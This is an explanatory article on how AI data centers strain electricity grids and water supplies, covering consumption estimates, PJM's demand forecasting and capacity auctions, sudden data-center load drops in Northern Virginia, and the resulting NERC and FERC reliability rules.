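# Competition between AI data centers and communities for electricity and water

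## What AI data centers draw from the places that host them

A data center is a building or campus full of computers, with its own power and cooling equipment. Companies have run data centers for decades to host websites, store files and process payments. Since the early 2020s, developers have also built data centers around the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest of these sites use as much electricity as a city. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove, and some cooling designs evaporate large amounts of water on hot days.

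Households, farms and factories near a data center depend on the same power lines and often on the same reservoirs or wells. In the United States, sharing these resources has become a political dispute. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) lists higher utility bills, water consumption, noise and air pollution among the concerns behind local resistance to new projects. How serious the concerns about bills and water are depends on how much electricity and water a site uses, and when.

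### Power, energy and efficiency

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. Engineers state a large site's power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Household bills list energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and national statistics list it in terawatt-hours (TWh), where 1 TWh is a billion kWh. A 1 kW heater uses 10 kWh in ten hours. A site's peak power determines how large the lines, transformers and power plants that supply it must be, and its energy use determines how much fuel those plants burn.

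Load factor, a customer's average demand over a year divided by its highest demand, connects peak demand to annual energy use. A data center campus that peaks at 1 GW and averages 0.8 GW has a load factor of 80% and uses about 7 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. A typical US home uses around 10,500 kWh a year, so the campus uses as much energy as roughly 670,000 homes. Other comparisons give different numbers of homes because they assume a different load factor. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute equates a 1 GW data center with 800,000 homes (EPRI, 2026), which fits a site that runs at full power all year. At a load factor of 50%, the same campus would match about 420,000 homes.

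The gigawatts in a developer's announcement can mean either the computing load a building can serve or its connection capacity, which is the maximum power the owner asks the utility to supply, including cooling and a safety margin. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, because owners install spare equipment and take machines down for maintenance, though they add that good records are scarce. A campus can therefore average 80% of its own peak demand and still use much less power than it requested. New buildings also take several years to fill with computers. For these reasons, EPRI treats announced capacity as a sign of planned development and advises against reading it as a forecast of peak demand.

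Some of the power a data center draws never reaches its computers. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At 1.3, a site that draws 1 GW delivers about 0.77 GW to its computers and uses the rest mostly for cooling and electrical losses. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked owners and operators for their annual figures and found an average of 1.52. New sites routinely reach 1.3 or lower. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) explains that the average falls slowly because many older facilities still operate and dilute the effect of the new ones.

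Smith and colleagues get a lower US average PUE, 1.45 in 2024, because they divide total data center electricity nationwide by the electricity used for computing, which gives large, efficient sites more weight. They estimate about 1.14 for facilities that serve AI, based on simulations of cooling systems rather than meter readings. A low PUE is also an incomplete measure of what a town gives up, because evaporative cooling lowers the ratio by using water in place of electricity, and PUE doesn't count water.

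### Why AI computers use so much power

Operators stack computers, called servers, in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. For more than a decade the most common design has allowed 4 to 5 kW per rack. Donnellan and colleagues found that 24% of operators now have some racks of 30 kW or more, and a few have racks above 100 kW.

AI servers use more power than ordinary servers because of their chips. An ordinary server relies on one or two general-purpose processors, which sit idle for much of the day. An AI server adds several accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and each can draw around a kilowatt. Smith and colleagues estimate that a server with eight accelerators averages about 4 kW over the year, nearly as much as a whole ordinary rack. Large models also run across many chips that constantly exchange results. Shorter connections speed up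 this exchange, so designers pack the chips together, and one Nvidia system holds 72 in a single rack. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 one advanced rack could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

How steadily the machines run depends on their job. Training builds a model from large sets of data, and a training cluster works on one job for long stretches. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests, so its workload rises and falls with the number of requests. Operators must install enough machines for the busiest hour, so many sit idle at other times. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers work at 80% of their computing capability on average and that inference servers will reach only 20% by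 2030.

Idle servers still draw power, so low use does not translate into equally low consumption. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as follows:

average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

A server that draws 10 kW when working and 2 kW when idle averages 8.4 kW at 80% utilization and 3.6 kW at 20%. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power is much higher in practice, because operators keep machines in a more active state so they can respond quickly. If idle power were 3 kW and utilization 30%, the inference server would average 5.1 kW. Changing these two assumptions together raises their projection for all US data centers in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh. No other single scenario they tested changes the total as much.

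### Why sites cluster

Data centers first gathered where long-distance fiber-optic cables met, most notably in Northern Virginia, because nearby sites can exchange data with little delay. Others went where land was cheap and tax terms were favorable. EPRI finds that tax breaks and other state and local incentives are still key to most siting decisions, but that developers increasingly prioritize large amounts of power, available land and fast permits. Very large training centers in particular have spread to new states. Fast access to power matters because a data center can open within two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, while power plants and transmission lines usually take longer.

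Because data centers cluster, national averages are a poor guide to local conditions. According to EPRI, data centers already use more than 25% of Virginia's electricity and could use 41 to 59% by 2030. Watten and colleagues put the current share at over 20%. EPRI expects that data centers' share could pass 20% in up to seven more states by 2030: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming.

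### National and world totals

Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, more than double their consumption five years earlier, according to Watten and colleagues. The worldwide share is about 1.7%. The IEA estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, and its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives total world consumption as 28,600 TWh.

| Estimate | Area | Recent use | Projection for 2030 |
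|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 192 TWh in 2024 (4.7%) | 649 TWh, range 521–843 (9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI | United States | 177–192 TWh in 2024 (4–5%) | 380–790 TWh (9–17%) |
| IEA | World | 485 TWh in 2025 (1.7%) | 950 TWh (around 3%) |

The IEA's newest projection is slightly higher. Its November 2026 World Energy Outlook projects that data centers worldwide will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario (reported in Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It also projects that natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centers by then (reported by Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

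The two US projections start from different evidence. EPRI counts building projects. Its low case includes most of those under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high case includes everything in both groups and 30% of the projects in early planning. Smith and colleagues start with forecasts of chip and server shipments, estimate how long each machine will last and how much power it will draw, and add the power needed for cooling. The two methods give overlapping ranges, which is some reason to trust the projections.

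The percentages are harder to compare than the terawatt-hours. EPRI's 790 TWh is 17% of US electricity, while the 843 TWh at the top of the Berkeley Lab range is 15.3%. The Berkeley Lab share is lower because Smith and colleagues divide by a forecast in which other electricity use also grows, by 24% between 2024 and 2030. In that forecast, data centers would account for about a third of the growth in US demand.

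The US and world figures also don't fit together. If the United States used 649 TWh in 2030, the IEA's world total of 950 TWh would leave about 300 TWh for all other countries, not much more than the roughly 250 TWh they used in 2025. In 2025 the IEA projected that the United States would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. Their assumptions are more recent, but they include sending every custom AI chip in the forecast to the United States, which probably makes their estimate somewhat high.

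Smith and colleagues do not model shortages of grid power or changes in regulation, so their projection is closer to what the industry would use if it could connect everything it buys. The IEA does expect bottlenecks in chips and energy equipment to make much faster growth before 2030 less likely. Efficiency is another uncertainty, because the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, little more than half what the 1 GW campus uses. But video generation and agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text query.

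### How much of the total is AI

EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25% of data-center electricity today. Smith and colleagues project that AI servers will use 55% of the total in 2030, not counting the electricity to cool them. The IEA, which counts whole buildings, estimates that electricity consumption at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025 and will triple between 2025 and 2030. These figures measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. A building designed for AI also runs storage and network equipment, and an ordinary data center may run some AI.

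The underlying data are also limited. Makers of custom chips usually report revenue without saying how many chips each customer received, so analysts must estimate the number from sales and prices. Even past totals change when analysts revise these estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives US use in 2023 as 176 TWh, a figure from the previous edition of Berkeley Lab's report. The new edition implies about 168 TWh.

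Direct measurement of data centers' energy use has only just begun. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) started voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C., area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in these places and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data center. In April Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which the agency's administrator said it planned a mandatory survey.

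### Who decides

No single office approves a 1 GW campus. The developer usually goes first to the electric utility, the company or public body that owns the local wires. The utility studies whether it can serve the load, decides what new equipment is needed and signs the supply contract. In many regions, a grid operator balances supply and demand across the wider network and runs the wholesale market, where power plants sell to utilities. The largest is PJM, which serves about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. ERCOT does the same job for most of Texas. In much of the Southeast and West, utilities balance their own systems.

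The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. Its authority over prices mostly doesn't extend to the ERCOT grid in Texas, which has few links to neighboring grids. State utility commissions approve what private utilities charge households and businesses, which gives the commissions a large say in how those utilities divide the cost of new lines and plants among customers. City-owned utilities and cooperatives often set their own prices.

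Water and land are local matters. The city water utility decides whether it can supply a site and on what terms, though state water law usually applies if the developer drills wells instead. The county board or city council controls zoning, which determines what an owner may build where, and often negotiates local tax terms. It can turn down a project because of noise or the loss of farmland, but it does not set the price of electricity. A resident normally has to take a complaint about noise to the county and a complaint about a higher power bill to the state utility commission. If the increase began in the wholesale market, the grid operator and FERC are responsible for the rules behind it.

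## How large computing loads strain an electric grid

A developer that wants power for a large data center applies to the local utility, giving the site's location, the megawatts it will need and its target opening date. The utility adds the new load to a computer model of its network and looks for lines, transformers and substations that would overload. It builds the necessary upgrades and then connects the site, a step engineers call energization. Demand climbs over several years as the building fills with equipment.

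### Where the connection process goes wrong

Applying for electric service commits a developer to very little, so a utility's list of applicants includes both campuses under construction and projects that are still only proposals. Developers typically become more committed in stages, starting with a feasibility study, followed by a preliminary agreement, a construction commitment and finally a contract for electric service. Until the later stages, the utility has little way of knowing which projects are likely to be built.

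Grid companies have traditionally studied whether the network can carry enough power to a customer. They also need to predict how the customer's equipment will react when something fails nearby, and many lack the data to do so. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, warned the industry about large loads in 2025 and was alarmed by the replies. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*, NERC concluded that grid companies "generally did not have sufficient processes, procedures, or methods" for computing loads. In June 2026, FERC objected to a similar gap in PJM's rulebook, which did not specify how fast a large load may raise or lower its demand, or which disturbances the load must withstand without disconnecting.

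Upgrades are usually the slowest step, and the wait varies by site. A campus beside a substation with spare capacity may need little new equipment, while another may need a new high-voltage line. PJM has proposed studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Any construction would take additional time.

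Once a utility starts supplying power to a new customer, it still has to guess how quickly the customer's demand will grow. Utilities' assumptions vary widely. According to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, a presentation for PJM (Mooney, 2025), a cooperative in Northern Virginia assumes an average of four years to reach full demand, while the utility company Exelon assumes five or eight.

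### Why demand forecasts err

PJM, which has no queue of its own for large loads, relies on utilities to report the new loads they expect each year, reviews the reports, and adds the projects it finds credible to its long-term forecast (PJM, 2026). The forecast helps determine how much capacity PJM buys and which lines it plans, so an error in a utility's report can lead to spending across the region.

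Duplicate requests are one source of error. A developer that needs one campus may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can get power first. Each utility may find the request plausible and report it in full. If three utilities in PJM report the same 1 GW campus, the total includes 3 GW for a project that will use at most 1 GW, or none in PJM if the developer builds in Texas instead. Utilities also have reason to include doubtful projects, because a utility that leaves out a real one may not have enough power to serve it.

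PJM tightened its screening for the 2026 forecast. According to Mooney, PJM staff sorted projects into "firm" ones, which had a service contract or construction commitment, and "non-firm" ones. Only firm projects could affect the capacity auction, in which PJM buys supply for future peaks. Unless a utility had evidence for a different figure, the staff assumed a data center would use 70% of the capacity it requested and take at least three years to reach that level.

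Non-firm projects received much larger discounts. In most utility areas, a non-firm project that asked for 1,000 MW counted as zero before 2030. For 2030 onward, the staff took 70% of the request, halved that to 350 MW, and often reduced it further to fit national projections. Mooney explains that the non-firm requests added up to far more than any plausible share of national growth. The staff read those projections as supporting up to about 30 GW of data center growth in PJM between 2025 and 2030.

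These percentages are judgments and could be too high or too low. The 70% is well above the roughly 50% of connection capacity that Smith and colleagues estimate data centers use on average over the year. But a planner who has to cover the hours of highest demand has good reason to assume more than the average.

In January 2026 the new screening led PJM to cut its forecast of peak demand in summer 2027 from about 164 GW to about 160 GW. Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026) attributes the cut to projects, including data centers, that had no firm service or construction commitments. PJM executives had been warning that the requests they received through utilities had grown to irrational levels. PJM still expected demand to grow 17% by 2030 and to pass its 2006 record of about 165 GW in summer 2028.

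Observers disagreed about whether the forecast cut would eliminate PJM's capacity shortfall. *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, from R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, treats the lower forecast as evidence that the commitment test works and suggests that the shortfall in PJM's last capacity auction could become a surplus. Sean Kelly, who runs the forecasting company Amperon, told Bloomberg that PJM would still be about 2 GW short. The test also only delays some demand because, as R Street explains, PJM moves uncommitted projects beyond the auction's three-year window, and they can still come back later.

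A larger revision followed in the autumn. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of new supply with an initial target of 6,800 MW. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the purchase could shrink by more than 90%, to as little as 630 MW, as Howland reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

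The target could move so far because a shortfall is a small difference between two very large numbers. The 6,800 MW shortfall is only about 4% of a peak near 160 GW, so a 4% error in the forecast is enough to create or remove all of it. State ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor, an independent watchdog, want PJM to delay its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

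PJM has added more checks for the forecast it will publish in January 2027. Utilities must now report the contract status of each project, give their state regulators a chance to comment, and ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere. PJM has also hired a consultant, Charles River Associates, to assess data center growth independently. The duplicate check depends on customers' answers, so contracts are probably stronger evidence.

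These revisions leave demand in the 2030s uncertain. In August 2026, PJM said that data center demand in its region could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Planners therefore have to prepare for large growth while doubting many of the individual projects behind it.

### Too little generation at peak

A power system needs enough plants to meet demand in its most difficult hours, with a reserve for breakdowns and bad weather. The reserve margin is the extra supply as a percentage of expected peak demand. A region with a 150 GW peak and 174 GW of dependable supply has a margin of 16%. If data centers add 10 GW to the peak and supply stays the same, the margin falls to under 9%.

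Data centers that run steadily draw nearly as much power on the coldest morning of the year as on a mild afternoon, so they add to demand when homes need the most heating. In its January 2026 long-term assessment, NERC forecast that summer peak demand across the grid would rise 24% in ten years, mostly because of data centers.

Planners measure this risk as the expected number of days a year on which supply will fall short of demand. The usual US target is one day in ten years. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports on a study for Pennsylvania's utility commission that modeled a worst case with shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the target. The model's main input is data center growth, which can change quickly, as the autumn revisions in PJM show.

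NERC's near-term assessments are less alarming. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC identified no high-risk regions for summer 2026, although analysts considered this a temporary reprieve. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) covers NERC's latest assessment, from November 2026. NERC expects demand to grow in the coming winter in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed, partly because of data centers, but the supply outlook has also improved. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that El Niño weather and rapid load growth still present "unique challenges" and that operators may need to ask for emergency support.

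NERC singled out areas in the Midwest, the Southeast and New England, where limits on transmission lines and gas pipelines could leave supply short in extreme weather, as Walton reported in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (2026). FERC expressed more concern in its winter assessment. It found that the country has more generation than last year but a smaller margin for error because data center demand has surged, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026).

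### Too little transmission to one place

A region can have plenty of power plants and still be unable to serve a new data center campus because the lines into that area are full. Operators also can't load all the equipment to its limit, because the system has to keep running if any single line or transformer fails.

Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, supply a district that uses 900 MW. If a new data center added 300 MW of demand, each line would carry 600 MW with both working. If one failed, the other would have to carry all 1,200 MW and would overload. The utility can safely add only 100 MW before it needs another line, even though the two lines together could carry more than twice what the district uses.

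Clustering makes this problem common. According to Mooney, 67% of PJM's data center load was in one part of its territory in 2025. PJM expects the largest share in any one area to fall to 36% by 2030 as construction spreads. This relieves the oldest cluster but requires new lines in places that have never needed any that large. A regional forecast can't show where those places will be. If a developer moves a 1 GW project from one county to another, PJM's total stays the same, but one utility may have planned an upgrade it no longer needs while another hasn't started the one it now needs.

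### Sudden loss of load

Large loads can also strain a grid by disconnecting suddenly. Supply and demand on a grid must stay in balance from moment to moment, and in North America a balanced grid runs at a steady frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. If a large amount of demand vanishes, generators briefly produce more than customers use and frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Large enough swings can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they had little reason to prepare for the loss of many customers at once.

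NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an event in Northern Virginia at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024. A lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line. The utility's equipment cut power to the line and then tried to restore it automatically, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The area had six faults in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. During the faults, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

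Data centers protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries that takes over at once. Many UPS systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch these back by hand. Some data centers also had a control that counted the dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it to the grid.

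The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and stayed off for hours. In all, customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW, all of it data center load. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators switched off voltage-support equipment to lower it. NERC concluded that the event posed no serious danger, but that the risk would increase as the load grew.

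Only the arrester malfunctioned. The utility's system retried the line and the data centers' controls counted dips as designed, and NERC attributes most of the lost load to the interaction of the two. A second drop of about 1,500 MW followed in the same area on February 17, 2025. NERC has since counted two customer-initiated drops of more than 1 GW, and many smaller ones, at data centers during 2025, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services. Crypto-mining sites, the subject of a 2026 NERC review, drop load in a similar way during faults that the grid's protection has cleared normally.

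The largest event so far came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, 2,970 MW of data centers switched to backup power first. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group of 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a net drop of about 3,800 MW. Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, under NERC's 30-minute limit. The second disconnection is more worrying than the first because it means that losing one group of data centers can cause another to disconnect.

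In their reviews of the 2024 and 2026 events, neither NERC nor PJM attributes a blackout to data centers. PJM reported no significant reliability impact in 2026, though it had to act fast to keep the system stable. The role of data centers would be harder to determine in a generation shortage. On a freezing evening, the weather, failed power plants and everyone's demand would all contribute, and analysts would have to estimate the data centers' share.

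### What regulators now require

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, Level 3, with seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan and run the grid. According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), it was only the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history. Utility Dive reports that it followed sudden disconnections and rapid swings in data centers' demand. The chips in a training cluster work in step, so a pause in the computation can lower a whole site's demand at once.

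NERC's 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, covers existing and new sites, including those built beside power plants. Planners were to collect details such as each site's minimum and maximum demand, the share of that demand that comes from computers, and the settings of its backup systems. Grid companies had to report their progress by August 3, but the actions themselves are voluntary, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*.

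NERC's enforceable standards did not apply to data centers. On July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to write standards that do by the end of 2026. The October draft of these standards would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

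The first set of NERC standards will not address the cause of the Virginia events. PJM expects NERC to set requirements for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, only in 2027. Texas's ride-through rules took effect on August 1, 2026. In September, PJM (2026) proposed requiring existing and future large loads to stay connected during faults that the grid clears normally, with a transition plan for existing sites.

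The electronics in wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and the industry moved from voluntary guidance to mandatory standards. Savalia expects the same for data centers and urges their owners to supply accurate settings now, because planners will otherwise assume the worst. In Texas, ERCOT advises planners who doubt a site's settings to assume that the site disconnects if voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and doesn't return during the simulation. Savalia also concedes that compliance will be costly. Some sites need only new settings, but others need design changes that take years, and some existing equipment can't ride through a fault.

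## How expected data centers raise the price of reserve capacity

PJM buys supply ahead of time through its capacity market, so a forecast that includes data centers can raise other customers' costs before those data centers open.

Generators in PJM sell energy, the electricity they produce hour by hour, and capacity, a promise to be available when supply is tight. Capacity payments exist because a plant that runs only when supply is tightest may not earn enough from energy sales alone. PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $325 for the year starting in June 2028.

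### How the auction works

PJM holds a main auction for each supply year, which runs from June to May. The auction normally takes place about three years ahead, but delays have shortened the gap. The July 2026 auction took place about 23 months before the start of the 2028/29 supply year.

PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand. The figures in its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) imply a peak of about 165,950 MW for 2028/29. PJM then simulates thousands of possible years of weather, demand and breakdowns to find the reserve margin that meets the one-day-in-ten-years target. That margin was 20%, which brings the total to about 199,100 MW of plants and other resources.

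PJM doesn't count those resources at full size, because some will fail or run short of fuel when the grid needs them most. It rates each type by how much it helps in the riskiest hours. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility commission, gives the example of eight-hour batteries. If adding 100 MW of them reduces the expected shortage as much as 70 MW of a perfectly reliable plant would, PJM counts them as 70 MW. Ratings across the region average about 78%, which turns 199,100 MW of actual resources into a reliability requirement of 156,013 MW. The auction quantities below are in rated megawatts.

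Some utilities opt out of the auction and arrange their own plants. For the rest, plant owners submit the lowest price at which they would promise to be available. Nearly all existing plants must take part. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets a demand curve it has drawn in advance. Every accepted seller receives the price at that point, called the clearing price, even if it offered to sell for less. PJM charges the cost to the companies that supply retail customers, which pass it on to those customers.

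The demand curve stands in for customers, who can't bid for reliability themselves. According to Lahvis and colleagues, the current curve sets the price at its maximum when supply is 99% of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5%, and zero at 106%. The price can therefore double over a range of less than 4,000 MW, about the size of four large data center campuses. In the last three auctions, a temporary price cap and floor, which were $325 and $175 for 2028/29, have overridden much of this curve.

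### Why a small rise in demand can cost billions

Suppose plant owners offer 100,000 MW at $50 per MW-day and another 1,000 MW at $300. A grid operator that needs 100,000 MW pays $50 for all of it, or about $1.8 billion over a year. If new data centers in the forecast raise the need to 101,000 MW, the price for all of it rises to $300 and the total to about $11.1 billion. A 1% increase in demand has raised the cost sixfold. Of the increase, $0.1 billion pays for the extra 1,000 MW and $9.1 billion goes to plants whose owners would have accepted $50.

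PJM's auctions moved toward this steep part of the supply curve. In the 2024/25 auction, PJM turned down about 8,500 MW of offers from power plants and customers willing to cut their use. In the 2025/26 auction, it turned down only about 1,000 MW, and the price rose ninefold.

The two auctions are hard to compare directly because more than demand changed between them. PJM introduced stricter plant ratings for 2025/26, after many gas plants failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. The utility serving much of Virginia also joined the auction after years of arranging its own supply.

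### Prices and shortfalls since 2024/25

The table lists PJM's auction results and the simple annual cost of 3 kW of peak demand, roughly what a large central air conditioner draws.

| Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Auction total | Reserve margin (target) | Cost of 3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | $296 |
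| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | $356 |

The last column is 0.003 MW times the price times 365 days. Actual charges differ, partly because PJM converts each megawatt of peak demand into about 0.94 MW of rated capacity for 2028/29, which lowers the $356 to about $335. Suppliers may also have signed contracts at other prices, and many utilities spread the cost over all the electricity a household uses.

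In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity at $325 per megawatt per day, for a total of $16.4 billion over the year. Utilities that opted out supplied another 10,864 MW, bringing the region to 149,182 MW, about 6,830 MW below the requirement. The previous auction had fallen short by about 6,500 MW. PJM cautions that a shortfall would not necessarily cause blackouts, but would leave the system with thinner reserves and more risk.

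High prices have attracted little new supply. The July purchase included about 525 MW of new or upgraded plants, less than 0.4% of the total and down from 774 MW in the previous auction. Total offers rose by 3,447 MW, mostly because PJM raised the ratings of existing plants and owners left fewer plants out of the auction, but the requirement also rose by about 3,600 MW. PJM uses the same ratings to convert its reserve target into rated megawatts, so the change in ratings caused roughly two-thirds of the increase in the requirement and did little to close the gap.

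### How much of the cost the monitor attributes to data centers

PJM's market monitor, the company Monitoring Analytics, measures the effect of data centers by removing them from the demand forecast, recalculating the auction and comparing the result with the actual one. According to its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the July 2026 total, or 38%. Over four auctions they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

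| Year of supply | Data center demand in forecast | Cost attributed to data centers | Cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $9.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $7.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $6.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

The amount attributed to data centers fell even though their forecast demand nearly tripled, probably because of the price cap. The cap kept the actual total from rising much after 2026/27, while the cost of the auction without data centers kept growing. Data centers don't explain the whole increase, as Monitoring Analytics itself says. Without them, the July auction would still have cost more than four times as much as the 2024/25 auction.

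Unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, which covered 2027/28, Utility Dive reported. Existing data centers made up nearly a quarter of the data center demand in the forecast but only about $0.3 billion of the cost. This is because the calculation removes the unbuilt sites from the forecast first. That already moves the auction off the steepest part of the supply curve, so removing the existing sites as well saves little more.

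Other customers don't pay the full amount attributed to data centers, because data centers pay capacity charges too. Data centers make up about 13% of forecast peak demand for 2028/29. If they paid 13% of the $16.4 billion total, or about $2.1 billion, other customers would pay about $14.3 billion, roughly $4 billion more than in an auction without data centers. This estimate assumes that every expected site opens on time. If sites are late or never open, other customers pay more of the total. PJM holds smaller auctions later to adjust for changes in the forecast, but Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) calls the price effects of data centers "not reversible".

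The same method would assign a large cost to any big group of customers, since removing 21,000 MW of homes from the forecast would also lower the price. The case for singling out data centers depends on their share of the growth in demand. Calpine Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025) attributes 5,100 MW of that auction's 5,250 MW increase in forecast peak demand to data centers. Monitoring Analytics concedes that supply might have tightened eventually without them. But according to the trade publication RTO Insider, it describes that path as "relatively slow", which would have given investors more time to respond.

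The total wholesale cost of power, which includes capacity, averaged $116.53 per megawatt-hour from January to July 2026, up about $37 from the same months of 2025. Energy accounted for about $24 of the increase, partly because prices spiked during a January storm, and capacity accounted for about $11. Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centers' effect on the capacity market added $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour, to the 2026 average. That estimate leaves out any effect data centers had on energy or transmission prices.

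### The dispute over PJM's model

Some critics place more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to set its reserve target and rate power plants. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, they conclude that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 GW. They say the model doesn't properly account for the extra power gas turbines produce in cold, dense air, or for the winter preparations plant owners have made since Elliott.

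They calculate that a better model would have saved customers $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction, with PJM buying only 14 MW less, and $4.9 billion in the 2026/27 auction, with PJM buying 800 MW less. These savings make up nearly all of their $12 billion estimate. Savings that large from such small changes in quantity are plausible when the supply curve is steep.

PJM rejects the argument about winter because, according to Lahvis and colleagues, it sees too little evidence that plant owners have solved the problem of many plants failing at once. Dropping past storms from the model could make the grid look safer than it is. In 2025 PJM hired the consulting firm E3 to review the model. E3 found several things to improve but judged the model generally reasonable and "fit-for-purpose".

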